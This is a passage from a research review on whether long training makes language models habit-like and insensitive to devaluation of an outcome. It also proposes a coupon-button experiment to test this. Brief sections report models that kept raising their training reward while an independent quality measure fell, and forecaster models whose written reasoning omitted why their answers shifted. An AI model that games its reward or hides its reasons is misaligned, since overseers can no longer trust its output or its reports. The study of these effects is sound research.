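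They traced the effect to the weights becoming more sensitive to changes. In smaller models they trained from scratch, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained.

The experiment did not measure immediate insensitivity, because no reward changed, or slow relearning, because the researchers compared the quality of the fine-tuned models rather than how fast they changed. If anything, longer pretraining had made the models too easy to change.

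Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this to the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step. Developers usually lower it as pretraining goes on. A simple case shows why that matters. Suppose the error is ½λw², where w is a weight's distance from its best value and λ is the sharpness, or how steeply the error curves. A training step with learning rate η changes w to:

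w ← (1 − ηλ)w

The weight settles only if λ is below 2/η. That limit is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.001, so a lower rate lets the network settle in sharper places. If a network that has settled where λ is 1,000 is then fine-tuned at a rate of 0.01, each step multiplies w by −9. Real training is more complicated, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not proved that language models follow this rule.

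They found that models fine-tuned at higher learning rates forgot more of their general abilities, even when the models had learned the new task equally well. They describe overtrained models as more prone to learn new features and forget old ones.

Two further studies suggest that the harm depends on the training method as well as the length of training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that avoiding sharp regions of the loss landscape during pretraining reduced forgetting by 80 per cent in one comparison. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that moving gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning did less damage than switching abruptly. Lyle and colleagues had found the same advantage for gradual change.

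### Drilling a model on the same solutions

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, came closer to overtraining as animal researchers use the term. He trained three versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, with 140 updates each. The "drilled" version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. The second was trained on 4,480 different solutions once each. The third was trained on the same problems as the drilled version, just as often, but with a new solution each time.

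The training taught them nothing new, since the original model could already solve about 95 per cent of the test problems. Sheikh then gave each version more training on something unrelated. One later stage was a single pass through ordinary instructions. Two harsher stages used three times the learning rate for 20 updates, one with instructions and one with puzzles that had bare answers and no reasoning. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

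| Version | Average views of each solution | Before later training | After one pass of instructions | After harsh instruction training | After harsh answer-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled, early copy | 1.1 | 95.4 | not tested | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| Drilled, middle copy | 3.3 | 95.1 | not tested | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| Drilled, final copy | 7.7 | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Different solutions | 1.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
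| Same problems, new solutions | 1.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The three drilled copies performed equally well before the later training, and only that training revealed that the extra practice had made the skill fragile. In rats, by contrast, overtraining is supposed to make lever pressing persist. The third version practised the same few problems just as often without harm, which shows that the damage came from seeing the same texts again. The amount of damage varied widely between runs, and Sheikh makes a claim only about the direction of the effect, not its size.

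The drilled model kept its ability to reason. After the harsh instruction training, five updates on new solutions closed 98 per cent of the gap between it and the version trained on different solutions.

Sheikh's experiment measured neither of the two kinds of inflexibility, but it shows a problem with devaluing an outcome by updating a model's weights. A heavily drilled model might stop performing the task simply because the update disrupted a fragile skill. If the harsh instruction training were scored as a devaluation test, the drilled model would have a D of 1 − 59.3/95.4, or 0.38, and the model trained on different solutions would have a D of about 0, even though no outcome had lost its value. The experimenter therefore needs a comparison copy of the model that receives an equally large update about an unrelated outcome, for the same reason that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats two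 kinds of pellet.

Very long fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to understand the news that an outcome has lost its value. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies a network that first learned an artificial grammar and then trained on a version with some of the rules deleted. The network stopped using the deleted rules long before it stopped recognising them in text the researchers supplied. After moderate fine-tuning, a model might therefore still understand a message about something it no longer does, but much longer fine-tuning might remove that understanding. The model's failure to respond to the message could then look like habit.

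### Reinforcement learning that continues past its peak

A language model can keep improving over hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes long training runs for agents that repair software. A 4-billion-parameter model reached its best score on a standard set of repair tasks, 64.2 per cent, after 250 steps. A 9-billion-parameter model kept improving until step 550, when it scored 65.7 per cent.

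Over the next 200 steps, the smaller model lost 8.6 points and the larger one lost 2.8. The smaller model's loss was a relative fall of 13.4 per cent, while its training reward fell by only 3.4 per cent.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a wider gap between the training score and an independent measure of quality, in models rewarded for meeting a written list of criteria. On medical questions, the independent measure peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score kept rising, to 72 per cent.

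These runs continued past the point where performance peaked, but the reward never lost its value. The models kept doing what earned them reward, although the designers no longer wanted the result. The runs included no measure of immediate insensitivity or relearning.

Researchers also watch for a fall in entropy, which measures how varied a model's choices are:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each choice. With ten equally likely buttons, H is 2.30. If one button has a 99 per cent probability and the other nine share the rest, H is about 0.08. Low entropy can slow relearning through policy saturation, but a low-entropy model can still be almost perfectly sensitive to devaluation. The long-trained agent that used a light to tell good food from spoiled is an example.

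Extended training may matter more through its effect on written reasoning. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), models trained only by reinforcing their correct answers wrote less and less reasoning, until they gave only the final answer. Rats similarly pause less at a fork in a maze after long training.

This suggests a way that long training could make a language model immediately insensitive to devaluation. If the model responds to devaluation only when it reasons, training that removes the reasoning would also remove the response. The model would still be able to interpret the news of the devaluation, and might act on it again if made to reason first. Sheikh did something similar by opening the model's reasoning section for it, but this did not restore the drilled model's accuracy after the harsh training. The study of shortened answers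 did not change the value of any outcome, so the idea remains untested.

### Changed rewards and reworded instructions

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) comes closest to measuring relearning after a change of reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict what people prefer. The researchers changed how much the reward model rewarded formatting, then tracked the language model over 400 more training steps.

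The model's response depended on β, the weight on staying close to an earlier version of the model. After the reward for formatting was cut, the model changed more than the researchers had forecast when β was 0.02, but stopped at about half the forecast change when β was 0.005. This is evidence about relearning, because the weights kept changing. It also shows that comparisons of relearning speed have to keep such settings the same. The results are averages over three starting models and do not compare short with long earlier training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes, but does not run, an experiment that would vary the length of earlier training.

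Changes in wording can also be an obstacle for trained models. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, trained small language models for 500,000 steps to act in text-based worlds. They presented the same goal, observations and possible actions in four different layouts. In a household task, training on one layout raised two models' success rates with that layout from at most 45 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The trained models did worse with the other layouts.

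A model may fail to follow a rewritten goal because it has learned to use only one kind of prompt, so the failure does not show that it is indifferent to the goal's value. Aissi and colleagues measured the immediate response to a change of wording. They did not test instructions that contradicted what the model had learned or vary the length of training. A devaluation test should present the outcome's new value in a format that the model has already learned to use, perhaps a line of the prompt that gave the outcome's value throughout training.

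### Twins with equal rewards and different histories

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (November 2026), Schulz kept the amount of training the same and changed how the rewards related to the model's answers. The design comes from experiments in the 1960s in which pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end each shock by pressing a panel, while its partner's panel did nothing. Most of the dogs without control later failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping a low barrier.

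Schulz used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that he had already trained to answer "B, then A" in a simple game. In the stricter of his two experiments, he trained both copies in each pair for 64 updates on the same answers, which he had written in advance. Each update covered eight rounds, two of which had the answer "B, then A", and exactly two rounds earned a reward. One copy was always rewarded for the "B, then A" rounds, while the other was rewarded for two rounds chosen without regard to the answers.

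Schulz then kept only the twins' weights and taught both a new game with different symbols, three options and three answers in a row. Over the first eight updates, the twin whose rewards had depended on its answers improved by 8.67 percentage points more than the other (95 per cent interval 7.71 to 9.45). It learned faster in all 16 pairs. If the two histories were equivalent, the same kind of twin would learn faster in all 16 pairs only once in 32,768 experiments.

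The faster twins also began the new game 2.92 points ahead. Schulz measured each twin's improvement from its own starting point, but he notes that a higher start can affect how quickly a probability rises.

In the other experiment, each twin chose its own answers, and the second twin received whatever rewards the first had earned. The first twins gave the rewarded answer in 98.6 per cent of their rounds. They still learned a new game faster than the second twins in all eight pairs, by 4.02 points on average. On two of the new game's target answers, the first twins started behind the second twins and then overtook them.

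Further comparisons showed that this was mainly a benefit of control. Copies that had no reward learning in the first game later learned about as fast as the twins without control. Copies that only imitated the first twins' answers, without receiving their rewards, gained 3.35 points over the copies with no reward learning, compared with 3.81 for the first twins. Practising almost nothing but one answer therefore made these models learn something else faster, although 64 updates is short training.

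Schulz measured how quickly models learned a new task. No outcome lost its value, so the experiments did not test for immediate insensitivity to devaluation. They also used small models and trained only part of each network, and all 16 pairs in the stricter experiment came from one starting model.

Even so, the result complicates any comparison of short with long training, because the relation between answers and rewards can change during training. Early on, a model gives varied answers, and the better ones earn more. Once it gives the same answer in all eight rounds of an update, any difference in reward between the rounds is due to chance. The later part of a long training run may therefore resemble the history of Schulz's slower twins. A loss of learning speed that looks like an effect of length could instead arise because differences in reward no longer reflect differences between answers.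 Schulz suggests testing the effect of such rewards in a real training run by assigning them at random for a growing share of the prompts.

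## The experiment proposed in November 2026 and how to run it

Schulz's twins trained for the same length of time but differed in how their rewards related to their answers. In the same month, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) proposed, but had not run, an experiment that varies the length of training instead, in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* Of several identical copies of an agent, some would practise briefly and others at length before an outcome lost its value.

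The November 2026 proposal concerns a psychiatric question: when an experiment on an AI agent can be evidence about a process in people, with compulsive behaviour as a worked case. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as other people did, but after hearing that some outcomes were now worthless, they more often kept responding for them. They also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Either their habits are too strong or their goal-directed control is too weak, and the two explanations predict different effects of training length.

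In the proposed experiment, the agent learns from rewards how to respond to each cue. The experimenter then devalues an outcome in one of two ways. In the silent version, its reward drops to zero in a separate phase, with no announcement. In the other, the experimenter tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Both copies then take a test without feedback. For an agent that keeps responding, Schulz and Scheuber derive these predictions:

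| Explanation | Brief against extended training | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess habit | Insensitive only after extended training | Intact | Restores sensitivity |
| Weak goal-directed control | Similarly insensitive after both | Impaired | Does not restore sensitivity |

Silencing means switching off the part of the network that leads directly from cue to response, without changing the input. Schulz and Scheuber leave out Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's account of habits without values because such habits would give the same results as excess habit.

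The first two columns can mislead. A standard policy network that receives no information about a silent devaluation and stores nothing about outcomes would match the prediction for weak goal-directed control, even though it never had such control. Garrett and colleagues' planning agent would match the prediction for excess habit, even though it has no habit pathway. Schulz and Scheuber base their conclusion on the third column.

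### The told copy

Language models learn from text that includes accounts of overtrained rats that keep pressing a lever. A model could therefore produce the expected result by imitating those accounts.

To test for this, Schulz and Scheuber propose using a told copy, which is the model from before training with the training history in its prompt. The history can be a written description or the training examples themselves. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the experiment cannot distinguish an effect of training from an effect of reading about it.

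A comparison of training lengths needs two told copies, one given a description of brief practice and the other of long practice. Both should first show on a separate task that they can use such a description, because a small model may be unable to. Even then, reading a history may not change a model the way learning from it does, so Schulz and Scheuber treat a told copy that lacks the effect as fairly weak evidence.

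The form of the history could also matter. Schmied and colleagues found that small language models tend to copy whichever action appears most often in their prompt. A copy told its history through a transcript of a hundred identical presses might keep pressing for that reason alone. Comparing it with a second copy told the same history in a one-sentence summary would help to show whether this is happening.

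Schulz and Scheuber also suggest asking other language models to forecast the result. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. For the habit experiment, they expect that models may forecast the excess-habit pattern in the first two columns. But by their own argument, a forecast made from a summary of the training shows only that an observer can predict the experiment's result.

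If a long-trained copy ignores a devaluation that a briefly trained copy responds to, then longer training changed its behaviour, whatever the told copies do. The told copies' results matter for explaining that change. An agent that never learned from text avoids the problem, so the experiment is worth running on one too.

### A task with some sensitivity to lose

Schulz and Scheuber outline the design. To run it, an experimenter needs a task in which the briefly trained copy responds to devaluation and further training does not keep teaching it to respond.

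Suppose a model sees the name of a room and presses one of two buttons. One button earns a coupon, which is red in some rooms and blue in others. The other earns a small fixed payment. A line in the prompt gives the current value of each coupon. In the first stage, the values vary, and the model learns to take the fixed payment when the room's coupon is worthless. In the main stage, it practises in new rooms where both coupons keep their full value.

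The model learns to use the value line in the first stage. The values then stay fixed during the main stage, so a habit can form.

The silent version needs the coupon because the model can redeem it without pressing a button. The experimenter can therefore make the coupon worthless without involving the action that earns it, as Adams and Dickinson did with pellets. This version also needs separate copies of the model, trained without the value line, because a line stating the old value would contradict what the model had just learned.

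### The procedure

1. Save a copy when performance levels off, and others after 2, 5 and 20 times as much training. Include the use of the value line when judging performance, since a model may master the buttons first.
2. Take the earliest copy and give it as many further updates as the latest one received, on an unrelated game.
3. Duplicate every saved copy. Devalue the red coupon for one duplicate, and give the other an equally large change that concerns a coupon it never earns in these rooms.
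4. Freeze the weights, clear the prompt and test each duplicate with no coupons or payments. Swap the button labels in half of the trials and count refusals separately.
5. Offer each duplicate a choice between coupons, to check that the devaluation worked.
6. Ask which coupon the practised button earns in each room.
7. Unfreeze fresh duplicates and measure how quickly they learn when the coupon really is worthless.

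The experiment needs copies of the agent saved at several points in training, because sensitivity can rise before it falls, or fall and recover. It also needs several runs from independent starting points, because copies saved from one run share their history and together count as one observation. If training length had no effect, six runs would all change in the same direction with probability 1/32.

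The unrelated game in step 2 separates the effects of practicing the response from those of further training in general. Schulz and Scheuber list several effects of the training procedure that could be mistaken for a psychological change, including forgetting and lost plasticity, and recommend a control that trains for the same number of steps on neutral data. Rewards in the unrelated game should depend on the model's answers as closely as they do in the main task, because a difference in this alone made Schulz's twins learn at different speeds. The control copy may also forget the buttons. Schulz prevented forgetting of a second game by including some practice on it in every update, and a little practice with the buttons would work here too.

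Step 5 is important because a failed devaluation looks like a habit. *Habits Need Time*, a preprint, explains some apparent habits in people this way. The experimenter should offer the coupons both outside the game and with the name of a practised room in the prompt, because an agent that infers contexts, like Garrett and colleagues', may refuse them only outside the game.

The model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for this check. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes 119 cases in which a model's forecast shifted but its reasoning did not mention the shift. A model might likewise take the devaluation into account without mentioning it.

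Schulz's method is a good starting point for the relearning test. He gave every copy a fresh optimizer (the procedure that sets the size of each training step) and measured performance after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates.

Schulz also separated a copy's starting answers from how far each update moves them. He built a linear approximation of each copy from its weights and swapped these two parts between twins. When each twin kept its own starting answers but both had the same response to updates, the predicted difference almost disappeared. In the habit experiment, the same swap could show whether a long-trained copy relearns slowly because it starts from an extreme preference or because each update moves it less. The approximation holds only for small changes in the weights, so it works best for the first few updates.

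### Little room for reasoning

In people, practised responses that are no longer correct appear mainly when time is short. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers has a similar chance to override a habit, so a test that allows this reasoning could miss the habit. The experimenter should repeat the test with the reasoning section left empty, so that the model has to answer immediately.

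A model can give different answers with and without reasoning even if it has no habit. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares the two conditions on forecasting questions. On 67 per cent of test questions, the immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. Reasoning mainly concentrated probability on the leading candidate, so removing reasoning changes how certain the model is before any devaluation. Each condition therefore needs its own non-devalued control.

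Some models perform very poorly without reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 got 96 per cent of mathematics problems right with reasoning and 2 per cent without. If such a model pressed the wrong button after devaluation, this could be because it couldn't do the task.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on tasks that require many steps in strict sequence, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot keep its accuracy without its written reasoning, so no amount of training would help on those tasks. The coupon task avoids this limit as far as possible because it needs only two facts: which coupon the button earns and what that coupon is worth.

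If the long-trained copy had formed a habit that reasoning overrides, it would show a loss of sensitivity to devaluation only when it answered immediately. Long training can also shorten a model's reasoning until only the answer remains. If that happens, the experimenter should add a run that makes the model reason first.

### How a stronger preference can look like a habit

Suppose devaluation lowers a briefly trained agent's probability of pressing from 0.90 to 0.30, and an extensively trained agent's from 0.99 to about 0.83. The second agent seems to have a habit, because its probability falls by only about 0.17, compared with 0.60 for the first.

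The odds, however, fall by a factor of 21 for both agents, from 9:1 to 3:7 for the first and from 99:1 to about 4.7:1 for the second. The shift in log-odds is therefore ln 21, or about 3.0, for each. Devaluation had the same effect on both agents' scores for pressing, but the extensively trained agent's score was 2.4 higher to begin with. When the probability is close to 1, a large change in log-odds changes it only slightly.

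The devaluation score D does not solve the problem, because it corrects for the starting rate by division. A fourth measure even makes the extensively trained agent look more sensitive. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) examines whether fine-tuned agents simply continue a familiar sequence of actions after their task has changed. It compares how costly the same response is to predict under the old task and the new one. The standard measure of this cost is −ln p, where p is the probability of the response. Dividing the cost after devaluation by the cost before it gives the last row of this table:

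| Measure | Brief training | Extended training | More sensitive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.60 | 0.17 | Brief |
| D | 0.67 | 0.17 | Brief |
| Shift in log-odds | 3.0 | 3.0 | Neither |
| Ratio of prediction costs | 11.4 | 19.1 | Extended |

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) wrote in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that psychologists have known about this problem since the 1970s but often overlook it. In one of their invented examples, people who studied a list of words only a little seem to forget it faster than people who studied it thoroughly. When the same results are converted from the probability of recall to the amount of information in memory, both groups forget at the same rate. Statistical software does not remove the problem, because a model unsuited to the scale of the data tends to produce false interactions (Domingue and colleagues,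 2022). In the pressing example, a linear regression would show an effect of training on sensitivity, but a logistic regression, which works in log-odds, would not.

Probability is the right measure for finding out how often an agent will do useless work. The extensively trained agent presses for a worthless outcome 83 times in 100, compared with 30 for the other agent, and this difference is real whatever its cause.

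Log-odds are better for testing whether training has weakened the influence of an outcome's value, if value and habit add together in a single score. This assumption is reasonable for a policy network, which usually computes probabilities from such scores.

But the assumption fails if two controllers take turns. Suppose an agent presses out of habit on nine choices in ten and behaves like the briefly trained agent on the rest. Its probability of pressing is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.99 before devaluation and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.93 afterwards. The fall of 0.06 is a tenth of the briefly trained agent's, which correctly reflects the share of choices that still depend on value. The shift in log-odds is 2.0, which would suggest that the agent had lost a third of its sensitivity when it had lost nine-tenths.

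From the same starting probability of 0.99, a stronger preference alone leaves the agent pressing 83 per cent of the time, while a habit that controls nine choices in ten leaves it pressing 93 per cent. An experimenter should report the raw probabilities so that readers can check both predictions.

Starting both copies at the same probability of pressing avoids much of the argument about which scale to use for measuring change. If both press with probability 0.90 before devaluation and the long-trained copy presses more than the other afterwards, it has changed less on any scale that preserves the order of probabilities. An entropy bonus can hold the probability at 0.90 during training. If pressing earns 1 more than the alternative, the bonus needs a weight of about 0.46. The bonus is also a useful test, because an effect that disappears under it probably depended on an extreme preference.

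Raising the long-trained copy's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, would be an unsuitable way to make the copies start level. Temperature divides every score by the same number, so raising it would also shrink the response to devaluation. In the example, the long-trained copy would start at 0.90 and fall only to 0.68, which could be mistaken for a habit.

Extreme probabilities are also hard to estimate from samples. With 1,000 choices, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.11 at a probability of 0.90 and 0.32 at 0.99. When the model answers without reasoning, the experimenter can read the probability of each button directly from its output, as Schulz did, but when the model reasons freely first, the experimenter has to sample.

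### Which results would count

| Result | What it means for the overtraining hypothesis |
|---|---|
| From the same starting probability, the late copy responds less than the early one, and both registered the devaluation | For |
| Both copies respond equally, with and without reasoning | Against |
| The early copy does not respond | Neither, because there was no sensitivity to lose |
| The late copy still wants the coupon when offered it | Neither, because the devaluation failed |
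| The late copy responds normally but relearns more slowly | Against immediate insensitivity and for slow relearning |
| The copy trained on the unrelated game loses as much sensitivity as the late copy | For an effect of further training, but not of practising the response |

A result against the hypothesis has to be precise. If the early copy's log-odds shift by 3.0 and the late copy's by 2.8, with an uncertainty of 2 either way, the experiment has not ruled out a large loss of sensitivity. Even a precise result would apply only to the range of training tested.

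A positive result could have several causes. If the late copy has lost the information about which coupon the button earns, that loss may explain why it keeps pressing. If it still has the information, the cause could be a strong link between cue and response or the split into separate contexts that Garrett and colleagues simulated.

The announced version helps to tell these apart, since a habit should persist even after an announcement in the room itself. An experimenter should run the silent phase in a setting as similar as possible to the game, because in Garrett and colleagues' simulations, agents that learned about the illness in a different place from the lever became insensitive after as few as 30 training trials. Those agents also learned to refuse the pellets faster than agents that stayed in one place, because they had no earlier experience in that context to overwrite. The experimenter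 should therefore also record how quickly each copy stops redeeming the coupons.

### What silencing requires

Silencing would test the habit explanation most directly, but only in an agent whose habitual and goal-directed parts the experimenter can tell apart. Schulz and Scheuber accept that this is rarely possible in current networks, because the same units contribute to many functions. It is possible in Han and colleagues' robot, which keeps habitual and goal-directed intentions separate by design, and Moskovitz and colleagues have already removed the default policy from their agent. In an ordinary language model, switching off units that respond to the room's name might simply stop the model from recognising the room. Testing the model on the non-devalued duplicate and some unrelated tasks would reveal such damage.

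Without silencing, the experiment relies heavily on behaviour in a simple task. Networks can solve simple tasks in many ways, so two agents that pass or fail the coupon test in the same way may work very differently inside. Harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that solve the same hard task are more likely to work alike. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this the contravariance principle, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives it a mathematical form.

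A harder version of the task would narrow the possibilities, but it should not require long chains of steps. If it does, the model may need to reason in writing, which would make the immediate-answer condition useless. Adding rooms, coupons and buttons would make the task harder without lengthening the chain. It would also divide the practice among more responses, which is one of the conditions that keep behaviour goal-directed in rats.
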